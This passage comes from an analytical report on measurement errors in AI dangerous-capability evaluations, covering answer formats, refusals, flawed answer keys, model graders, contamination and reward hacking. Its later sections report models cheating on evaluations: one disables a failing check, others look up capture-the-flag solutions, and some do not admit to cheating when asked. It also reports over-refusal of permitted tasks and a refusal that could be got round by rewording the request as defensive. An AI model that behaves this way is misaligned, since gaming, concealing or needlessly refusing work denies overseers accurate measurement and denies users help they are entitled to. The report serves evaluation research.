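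The filtered models scored at chance on the fill-in version but above it on multiple choice, even on the robust subset. The difference could come from clues left in the options, or from partial knowledge that helps only when a model can compare the options. One experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers altered the models' internal activations to bring out correct answers, and this raised scores on multiple choice but not on the fill-in version. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

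The format even affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did on the multiple-choice version, but slightly less on the fill-in version.

A chance-level score here is still weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. This scoring method came last in the MATH comparison, with a π of 0.07. It may work better on WMDP-Bio, because many biology questions need only recall, while mathematics problems need written working. But a model can have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the answer key's wording of it, and this method doesn't let the model reason first. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to compare models with each other, which requires less of a test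 than showing that any one model lacks the knowledge.

### When listed options lower the score

The fill-in version has only 1,076 of the 1,273 questions, because the other 197 can't be answered properly without their options. OpenAI's o3 identified these. Some ask which of the listed items is the best or worst, and others include an option such as "Both A and C". If a tester removed the options from such a question but kept the answer key, a model could give a sensible answer and be marked wrong.

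That is 15% of the test, far below the share that Chandak and colleagues lost, but the fill-in version is much less demanding. It only involves ranking four given answers, so questions with dozens of valid answers can stay in. The answer to one such question is "a" factor that could make a bacterium more harmful, but the answer key lists only one particular protein. That question would need a much longer key or a rewrite to be used in a written test.

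Showing the options can also lower a score. When no option is quite right, a knowledgeable model has to guess which one the question writer had in mind. One of the 197 questions is about why it is hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks in the historical record. Option A is unreliable data and secrecy, option C is the age of the reports and the heated politics around them, and option D is "Both A and C". The keyed answer is A. Since C is at least plausible, D is arguably the better answer, but a model that picks it gets no credit. In free response, the model could have given both reasons and let a grader decide.

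Some errors arise in grading, after the model has chosen. In most multiple-choice tests, a grading script searches the response for a letter or number. It may find nothing if the model writes out the option instead, or it may pick up a letter that the model mentioned only to reject. Lee and colleagues asked for the number of a program on a list of 53, so a model that gave the right name or miscounted by one could have lost the point, depending on the grader. A long response may also hit a length limit before it reaches the letter, and Chandak and colleagues found that models write more when they can see options. These errors are easy to find by reading a sample of the failed responses.

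Scores can also be low because the model has to find every correct item without knowing how many there are, as in SecureBio's all-or-nothing virology test. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of full credit with four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability c, and its errors are independent, it gets full credit on n statements with probability cⁿ. A model with 90% accuracy per statement would then get full credit 53% of the time with six statements and 35% with ten.

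OpenAI reports 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 virologists. If every question had six statements, those scores would correspond to about 91% and 78% accuracy per statement. The comparison between model and experts is still fair because both were scored by the same rule, but 55.5% doesn't mean the model is wrong about nearly half of what it says.

### One binder among five

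The same problem makes one of OpenAI's lowest scores hard to interpret. To test whether GPT-5.5 could help design proteins, OpenAI gave it sets of five similar proteins designed to bind to the same spot on a target. In laboratory experiments, exactly one protein in each set had bound. OpenAI did not tell the model that each set had only one binder. It had kept only designs that AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, confidently rated as binders, so the model couldn't rely on that rating. GPT-5.5 had a computer, a browser and predicted 3D structures. Its pass@4 was 0.4%, and OpenAI concluded that it had "minimal capability" to tell binders from non-binders.

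It is tempting to compare 0.4% with the 20% chance of picking the right protein out of five. But chance depends on what counts as a pass, which OpenAI does not spell out. These are the main possibilities for a blind guesser:

| What earns a pass | One attempt | At least one of four independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the binder, with one name allowed | 20% | 59% |
| Marking each protein correctly as a binder or not | 3.1% | 12% |
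| The same rule, for a model that always names two or more | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI is very unlikely to have used the rule in the top row, because a blind guesser with four attempts would exceed its 50% threshold for concern. An all-or-nothing rule fits that threshold better, but GPT-5.5's score of 0.4% is still far below chance. The data cover 492 binding sites. If each site had one problem, GPT-5.5 solved two, while someone flipping coins would have solved about 59.

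Random guessing would have scored much higher, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the score. The cause is probably that GPT-5.5 usually named several binders, or none. All five proteins looked good by the standard measure, so naming several is reasonable for anyone who doesn't know how many bind. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that answer gets no credit, even if the model put the true binder first. The other models also scored at or near zero: 3.46% for GPT-5.4, 3.13% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 0.0% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which had roughly ten times GPT-5.5's computing budget.

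OpenAI kept the number of binders at one because true binders are rare in practice, and to stop models from using simple tricks such as grouping similar proteins. Not telling the model the number is realistic, since a laboratory wouldn't know it in advance. But a laboratory that tests one design at a time only needs to know which to test first, not how many will work. OpenAI could have asked the model to rank the five proteins and counted how often the true binder came first. A result near 20%, the rate expected from guessing, would support its conclusion. The score of 0.4% does not, because a model that always ranked the binder first but named two proteins would have scored 0%.

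In July, OpenAI lowered the level of concern to 30% but still did not tell the model the number of binders. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the new level. By October, OpenAI seems to have dropped the test. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four other biological prediction tests in place of that one, alongside ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

### Refusals

A refusal can look like inability in any format, and it can distort a comparison between formats if the model refuses more often in one of them. Lee and colleagues counted both a model's own refusals and blocks by an outside filter as "denials". On the questions without a scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had denials in both formats, but Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently had them in only one. Denials were much more common on the scenario questions, especially for the four models with private weights. But denials can't account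 for the whole drop in scores on the scenario questions, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

The effect was larger when Lee and colleagues had models operate the software. One task was to score mutations in a Lassa virus protein with a published program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers expected to be among the most capable, declined every time, while many of the models that attempted the task had high success rates. If the results were treated as a measure of ability, these two models would rank at the bottom.

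A refusal may not stop a determined user. During development, one model refused to recommend software for redesigning a toxin, then offered to help if the user restated the goal as defensive.

As it did for Astra, OpenAI reported two scores for GPT-5.4 on its tacit-knowledge test: 65% with refusals counted as failures and 83.8% with them counted as successes. The 80% expert baseline falls between them. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about a quarter of the refused questions right, which would raise the lower score to about 70%. Dropping the refused questions gives 65/81.2, or 80%, the same as the baseline. But this assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest, and models probably refuse most often on the most sensitive ones.

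The higher figure is safer for an inability argument. If it is below the threshold, refusals can't be the reason the model scored below it. If it is above, as it was for GPT-5.4, the argument needs a test of a model that doesn't refuse. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is close to such a model, since OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores on that test. It scored nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, which could be due to the extra biology training, fewer refusals or both.

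Outside testers sometimes get a version of a model with the safeguards removed. Without one, refusals may leave too few answers to analyse. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on a protein-design task, it was on par with other leading models after a correction for refusals, but it refused so often that SecureBio could not analyse the results much further. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several variants of the same model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early variant without the outside filters rarely refused a set of requests about evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. Counting refusals as failures would have given the updated variant a score of zero.

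## What happens to valid answers that are missing from the key?

A correct answer that the grader marks wrong is harder to spot in a transcript than a refusal, because it looks like any other failure. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous prompts and unfair scoring among the "broken problems" that can make a model underperform, and describes them as common enough to treat as a standard risk. Auditors have measured how common these problems are in two widely used general benchmarks, but much less is public about tests of dangerous capability.

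### Four causes of false rejection

The yeast question can go wrong in four ways. The simplest is an incorrect key. Suppose the writer thought the readings went flat because the yeast had run out of sugar, and recorded "add sugar" as the answer. A model that correctly says "dilute the sample" then fails, while a model that makes the writer's mistake passes.

A key can also list only one of several right answers, as with the student who should have swirled the sample. If a question has k equally good answers and the model is equally likely to give any of them, it gives the listed one with probability 1/k, which is the acceptance rate a in the measurement equation for that question.

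Sometimes the test requires a detail that isn't in the question. In the version with tools, the grading program might look for the corrected growth curve in a column called "cells_per_ml". A model that solves the problem but names the column "cell count" would score zero.

Finally, the model may use a valid method that the test's author did not foresee. For example, it could count cells under a microscope instead of using the photometer, and a grader that searches the log for a dilution step would fail it. A longer key would not help much, because the author can't list methods they haven't thought of. The grader would have to check the result instead of the steps.

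### The ceiling on a perfect model

Suppose every question has exactly one right answer and a share e of the keys is wrong. A model that always answers correctly is marked wrong on exactly the miskeyed questions, so it scores 1 − e. If 15% of the keys are wrong, it scores 85%, and becoming more capable cannot raise that score.

For a model that makes mistakes, let p be the share of correctly keyed questions it answers correctly. Let r be the share of miskeyed questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

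s = p(1 − e) + r·e

The last term is the reason the loss can grow as models overtake the people who wrote the key. A model trained on what people write may share the question writers' misconceptions, and it gets credit for them. A stronger model corrects those misconceptions and loses the credit. Here is an invented example in which 15% of the keys are wrong:

| | Model that shares many of the writers' mistakes | Stronger model |
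|---|---|---|
| Right on correctly keyed questions (p) | 80% | 95% |
| Right on miskeyed questions | 30% | 95% |
| Repeats the key's error (r) | 60% | 2% |
| True accuracy on the whole test | 72.5% | 95% |
| Score | 77% | 81% |

The stronger model is better by 22.5 points but scores only 4 points higher. The weaker model's score was actually too generous.

Wrong keys also make up more of a strong model's failures. If a model is right equally often on both kinds of question and never repeats the key's errors, the share of its marked failures that were really correct answers is

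e·p/(1 − p(1 − e))

If an answer key marks 15% of a model's valid answers wrong and accepts no invalid ones, then 13% of the answers it marks wrong are actually valid for a model that is right half the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the share is 74%.

Building a hard test can raise e, because test makers often discard questions that current models already answer correctly. Suppose 5% of the draft questions are miskeyed, and current models get 70% of the others right but never match a wrong key. Discarding every question where the models' answers match the key removes most of the sound questions and none of the miskeyed ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 15%.

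### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, and its makers selected the questions in this way. Reviewers then checked the questions, but they did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

In 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind ProtocolQA, used human experts and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. The Decoder reports the result in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The stored answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected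 that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published lists of terrestrial gases. A model could reasonably have answered "radon", but it would be marked wrong.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own audits, in rounds of 300 questions, with several experts reviewing each question. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided whether to accept the question. When they found a repairable flaw, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them.

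| Audit | Questions | What counts as a problem | Rate | Ceiling if every flagged key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published research | 29% | 71% |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% | 85% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% | 82% |
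| The same audit, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% | 75% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Question or answer needed correcting | About 26% | 74% |

The last rate is an inference. Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 questions, but some of these had only a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect scores. They tested models on the whole exam and separately on the questions whose text or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole exam and 38.04 points on the changed questions, as expected if the changed questions made up 26% of the exam. The gains of four other models imply the same share, and those of the remaining two imply 24% and 29%.

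These rates are all imperfect estimates of e. A published contradiction doesn't prove an answer wrong, since papers contradict each other, and Phan and colleagues note that doctors often disagree about complex cases. Some of the corrections in *HLE-Verified* only repaired the question's notation. But Zhai and colleagues could not settle another 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, and some of those keys must be wrong too. For biology and chemistry, between a sixth and a quarter seems a reasonable guess.

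Corrections raised scores on the changed questions from 8–20% to 43–52% for the seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give results. On the whole exam, these models gained 8 to 12 points and their order stayed the same, so the errors mattered little for ranking them. But the errors would have put GPT-5.2 on the wrong side of a 40% threshold, since its score rose from 33% to 43% after the corrections.

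The gain may be somewhat overstated. The auditors used the models' attempts as evidence of which keys were wrong and used models to suggest some of the corrections, so a mistake that many models share could have ended up in the corrected key. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

One correction by Zhai and colleagues also shows how hard it is to tell a wrong key from a question with two right answers. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question is what share the target should accept in a sanity check where the same model plays both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because the two roles use different hardware routines whose rounding differs slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But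 someone who ran this check on a real machine could well see a number just below 1, so under the new key an experienced engineer's answer may be marked wrong. It might have been better to specify in the question whether it was about the theory or the machine.

Models' stated confidence offers an easy way to find suspect keys. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers match the key. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had been confidently giving answers that were marked wrong under the original key. A good place to start an audit is with questions that several strong models fail with high confidence, especially if they all give the same answer.

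The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis now includes this set in its main index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### Working code that fails the tests

The best evidence on unstated details comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Each task gives the model a reported problem in real open-source software and asks for a fix, which must pass every one of a set of tests the model can't see. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024, adapting an older benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for dangerous capabilities. One of its complaints about the original was that overly specific tests could reject correct solutions. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

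That screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't specify. The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

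In one task, the model had to fix a program that draws diagrams of code so that it would read type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote as part of the fix, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A model that put the same logic in a function with a different name would fail before the tests checked whether its fix worked.

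Another task came from a software update that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult, so it is a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. If the other tasks are sound, a model that solves every task as described, without guessing the hidden details, should score roughly 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so much of the apparent slowdown could have come from the tests.

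Some models got past these obstacles by remembering the original software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. This contamination raises scores, while the flawed tests lower them. If a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 flawed ones, it scores 80%, but it has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. An equally skilled model without such memory would score about 74%.

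τ³-Banking, a test of AI agents, provides an example of an unforeseen path. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version with a repaired grader. The old grader had made errors on runs in which something went wrong partway through and the agent recovered. Scores across the updated tests rose slightly and the rankings barely changed, so this fault was much less damaging than those in SWE-bench Verified. It still matters because recovering from setbacks is a large part of what makes an agent useful, and may be most of what a model has to do when running a cyberattack.

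### What does a low expert baseline mean?

OpenAI's expert baseline for TroubleshootingBench is only 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among the 12 scientists who took the test. The score may be low because the questions are very hard, or because the grader rejected valid answers that were missing from the key. Both could be true, since a question about an obscure fault is more likely to have several plausible explanations. If the grader had rejected three in ten valid answers and accepted no invalid ones, a scientist who scored 36.4% would have solved 52% of the problems.

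The experts' answers that were marked wrong can help distinguish hard or unclear questions from errors in the key. If the experts all give different answers to a question, it is probably hard or unclear. If most of them independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key should be rechecked. OpenAI publishes only a single baseline figure, which can't distinguish these cases.

A high human baseline is easier to interpret than a low one. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* had two audiologists answer 16 deliberately difficult cases and graded their answers the same way as those of four models. On one question asked about every case, the audiologists made a critical error in 1 of 32 answers, compared with 52 of 64 for the models. In 11 cases, all four models made a critical error and neither audiologist did. The questions were therefore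 answerable, and the grader did not reject nearly everything. This is weaker evidence that the models' answers were graded fairly, because audiologists learn the same conventions as the people who write audiology questions, and a sound but unconventional answer could still have failed. But the models' error rate was 81%, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the keys for ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, SecureBio's virology test or the main cyber tests. The work on WMDP-Bio looked for clues in the answer options and for questions that depend on those options, rather than at whether the keyed answers are right. The nearest evidence is therefore the audits of Humanity's Last Exam for biology and SWE-bench Verified for cyber, though neither transfers directly. Scientists wrote TroubleshootingBench from protocols they had used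 themselves, so they may have known their answers better than the question writers for Humanity's Last Exam did, but they could still have missed other good fixes.

Capture-the-flag tasks should suffer less from false rejection than either, because the model can break in by any route and the grader checks only the flag. But a missing file or an unreliable service in the environment can still make the flag impossible to recover, and OpenAI lists both as common faults. A task that no model has solved may be very hard or may be broken, and evaluators can't tell which from the score until a person has solved it.

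### Rubrics and model graders

One remedy for a narrow key is a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. A second AI model reads the response and decides whether each item is present. Unlike matching against a single stored answer, this method accepts different wording and gives partial credit.

RAND, the research organisation that tested models on choosing biological software, has been developing such graders. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write protocols for common laboratory techniques and scored them against rubrics with an automated grader. In preliminary checks the grader did as well as human experts using the same rubrics, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also said that the order of steps makes rubrics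 difficult to write, because a protocol may still work when its steps are reordered, or it may fail.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues carried out a more thorough validation for the part of their study in which models operated the biological programs EVEscape, which predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The main scores came from fixed rules applied to the output files. A jury of three AI models read the transcripts for further detail, such as whether the agent had checked its results, and decided each rubric item by majority vote.

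To test the graders, the researchers had a model edit transcripts so that each clearly met or clearly failed a particular rubric item. A biologist reviewed every edited transcript. This gave one passing and one failing example per item, or 16 to 18 transcripts per task. The researchers tried 14 candidate graders to find the best juries, then ran the chosen juries ten times on the same transcripts to see how stable the verdicts were.

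| Task | Transcripts | Accuracy of best jury | Accuracy of chosen jury, repeat test | Agreement between graders (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, fluorescent protein | 18 | 94.4% | 88.9% | 0.55 |
| ESM3, influenza protein | 18 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.52 |
| EVEscape, influenza protein | 16 | 75.0% | 68.8% | 0.08 |
| EVEscape, Lassa virus protein | 16 | 68.8% | 62.5% | 0.61 |

The first set of accuracies is probably too high. Fourteen candidates make 364 possible juries of three, and the jury that scored best on 16 transcripts was probably lucky. Accuracy was lower on every task in the repeat test, though some of the drop for ESM3 may be because the researchers used one jury for both proteins, even if another had done better on one of them. With samples this small, one transcript changes accuracy by about six percentage points. The result for the Lassa protein was 10 of 16 correct, and someone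 flipping a coin would do at least that well 23% of the time.

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Scott's π does but can handle more than two graders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The graders agreed most on the Lassa task, where the jury was least accurate. Three graders that make the same mistakes will agree with each other, so a high alpha doesn't prove they are accurate. A grader that gives the same verdict every time can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same verdict in all ten runs on every EVEscape influenza transcript but was right on 62.5% of them. On the Lassa task, GPT-5 Nano gave the same verdict in all ten runs on only half the transcripts.

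The measurement equation shows what such accuracy would do to a score. Half the transcripts should pass and half should fail, so the jury's accuracy is the average of a, the share of valid responses it accepts, and 1 − b, the share of invalid ones it rejects. It follows that

a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1

A model's score rises by a − b for each point of real improvement, and an accuracy of 62.5% gives a − b = 0.25. At that accuracy, two models that truly differ by 40 points would appear to differ by 10. At 88.9% accuracy, they would appear to differ by 31. We can't tell from these accuracies whether a jury errs by being too strict or too lenient. This matters when arguing that a model lacks a capability, because only strictness makes a model look weaker than it is.

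Some graders also refused to grade certain tasks. GPT-5 was the most accurate single grader on the fluorescent protein but refused to grade either EVEscape task, and two Claude models refused to grade the one on Lassa virus. A tester may therefore have to use a weaker grader on the material that matters most for biosecurity.

Even a perfect result in this validation would not show that the jury can recognise an unexpected solution, because every transcript tested whether the graders could find something on the list. Some rubric items also asked whether the agent had mentioned an idea, such as the need to keep certain parts of a protein unchanged, and an agent can act on an idea without mentioning it. This seems to have happened to Grok 4. Lee and colleagues explain that it got notably low marks on many of the ESM3 items because it returned very little of its reasoning, which left the graders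 little to assess. Its marks on those items therefore reflect how much it wrote more than what it could do.

### Can a weaker grader recognise a better answer?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a grader doesn't always need to match the model's knowledge. A grader that can run the code or compare a prediction with a laboratory result can accept an unfamiliar method. This is the main advantage of OpenAI's newer biology tests, which compare numerical predictions with measurements. This kind of checking doesn't work for most troubleshooting questions, because checking a new explanation would mean repeating the experiment.

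Without such a check, the grader can either reject every answer missing from the rubric, including valid ones, or use its own judgment. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, models grading without a key had to rely on their own judgment, and their errors were mostly wrong answers that they passed. Adding "or any other valid method" to the rubric is therefore likely to replace some false rejections with false acceptances, and this problem gets worse as the tested model gets better at writing plausible explanations. It is probably wiser to have the grader flag unfamiliar answers for people to review.

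Several reviewers are much better than one for this, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an expert notices a wrong key 70% of the time and mistakenly objects to a sound one 10% of the time. With three such experts working independently, the results depend on how many objections it takes to flag a key:

| Rule | Wrong keys flagged | Sound keys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert reviews | 70% | 10% |
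| Three review, one objection is enough | 97% | 27% |
| Three review, two must object | 78% | 3% |

The middle rule suits a first search, and the last suits a decision to change the key. This is also why the disagreement rate in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 18% to 25% when one dissenter was enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue for using several reviewers and letting the question's author reply, since the author may know of evidence that the reviewers don't. Real experts are less independent than the arithmetic assumes. Three virologists with similar training may all reject an unusual method that works, and SWE-bench Verified still contained flawed tasks after three engineers had reviewed each one.

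The later audit did better partly because it concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing. Developers could do the same with their own tests with modest effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's 43.5% on ProtocolQA corresponds to 47 correct answers out of 108, which leaves 61 for experts to review. Ideally, the experts would see the model's answers mixed with the keyed ones, without knowing which was which. If they judged 12 of the 61 to be valid, the model would exceed the 54% expert baseline. The scientists' rejected answers would need the same review, because the baseline might rise too.

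## When does an automatic check credit ability the model did not show?

Experts who review only the answers a grader rejected will miss every false acceptance. These errors can occur wherever a grader checks the outcome but not how the model reached it. A correct flag shows that the model obtained the secret string. A passed unit test shows that the code gave the right output for the inputs the test's writer chose, and a passed crash check shows that one particular input no longer crashes the program. Ignoring the method allows unconventional but valid solutions to pass, but it also passes a model that copies the table of cell counts in the yeast task.

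### Contamination and reward hacking

Contamination means that the model either memorised the answer in training or found it during the test. GPT-5.2, for example, had memorised details of the software behind SWE-bench Verified. *Background*, a 2025 page about cheating published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an experiment in which the company Scale AI blocked one website that hosts many benchmarks, and models' scores fell by about 15%.

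In reward hacking, a model exploits a loophole in the task or the grader to get credit without doing the work. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. The model may learn to raise the reward in ways its trainers did not intend. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a simple case in its own logs. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check inside a program fail. It switched off the check instead, and the unit tests passed.

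Some cases are both contamination and reward hacking, as when a model looks up the answer in a file left in the test environment by mistake. The distinction matters mostly for prevention, because new or private tasks guard against contamination, while preventing reward hacking requires a better grader or a better-sealed environment. It also affects detection, since a transcript shows a web search or a disabled check but often gives no sign that the model remembered the answer.

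Neither term implies that the model meant to deceive anyone. It may have thought that web search was allowed, and NIST argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for a measurement's validity. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute for reading the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and that they described what they had done as wrong in less than half of cases.

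### What reward hacking does to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR uses software and manual checks to flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people then decide whether to rescore them.

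GPT-5.4's horizon was first estimated at roughly 13 hours, but OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 once METR disallowed the successes that came from reward hacking. The horizon can halve like this even if fewer than half the successes were false. On a simple curve where a model with horizon h completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t), cutting h from 13 to 6 lowers the success rate on an eight-hour task from 62% to 43%. A few hacked runs on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

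The problem was much worse for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup, and calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
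| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and its tasks also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time without the shortcut, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The choice resembles the one about refusals, but the range of possible answers is far wider. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

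### Why two audits of Cybench disagree

Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks from past hacking competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported successful cheating in 0.3% of their Cybench logs. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found much more cheating when they ran 22 newer models once each on 23 of the tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once.

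The two audits use different denominators. The table shows their results alongside those of an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues that the Dreadnode paper cites.

| Audit | Runs it counts | Share of all runs | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes obtained by cheating | 0.3% | Not given |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Passes obtained by cheating | Not given | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | 15.4% | 37.1% |
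| Kouremetis and colleagues | All runs with any sign of cheating | 33.0% | Does not apply |

As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's rate of cheated passes is still about 50 times CAISI's. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. CAISI counted a run only if cheating produced the solution and a person had confirmed it, which left four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the model tried to cheat, so their 37.1% would include a pass in which the model searched for the challenge by name, found nothing useful and then solved it unaided. Unsuccessful attempts were common in CAISI's logs too, where every model tried to guess a flag at least once and no guess was right.

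The models and tasks also differed. CAISI searched old logs covering 40 tasks, and many of the logs came from models too weak to cheat well. Dreadnode used models from 2026 on tasks of medium difficulty. Both gave their agents a route to the internet, but Dreadnode's agents had dedicated tools for searching and reading web pages, and their basic instructions didn't mention cheating. Of the 167 Dreadnode runs with signs of cheating, 161 involved web searches, so most of the effect might have disappeared without those tools.

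How often a model tries to cheat depends on the setup. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 57% of Dreadnode's tasks when the instructions didn't mention cheating, on 30% after a short instruction not to, and on 9% after a stern warning. On AISI's own cyber tests, it tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Both sets of figures count attempts, so the difference isn't just that one includes failed attempts and the other doesn't. Because a cheating rate applies to a model in a particular setup, a developer can't use CAISI's 0.3% to show that results from a different test are reliable.

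### Would the model have passed honestly?

A model that cheated to pass a task may have been able to solve it without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reran the tasks with the short instruction, which told models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the solution. Across the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, cheated passes fell from 75 to 30 and clean passes rose from 130 to 174, so the total only changed from 205 to 204 out of 483. These are net changes, and a model's result can vary by about four tasks between runs by chance. Still, models seem to have often cheated on tasks they could solve.

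Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example. It passed 19 of the 23 tasks without the instruction, but only 8 of them cleanly. With the instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. Its raw score of 83% without the instruction was therefore a much better guide to its ability than the "corrected" 35%.

Disallowing a pass can itself be a grading error. Treating every cheated pass as a failure lowers b in the measurement equation, but it also lowers a, because some of those models could have done the task. The average clean rate was 36.0% with the short instruction and 34.4% with the stern warning, which still left 11 cheated passes. About 35% seems a fairer estimate of what these models could do without cheating than either 26.1% or 41.5%. Even that may be too high, because the audit looked for web searches and snooping in the test environment, which would not reveal whether a model remembered a published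 solution from training. The best way to settle a doubtful pass is to close the shortcut and retest the model, ideally on a new task of the same kind.

### Patches that stop a crash without fixing the flaw

In software repair, researchers can directly measure how much a narrow outcome check can miss by putting the same patch through stricter checks. Many benchmarks for repairing security flaws supply an input that crashes a program and accept any patch that stops the crash. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether models' patches stopped the crash, and then whether they passed the tests that each project's maintainers had added with the real fix.

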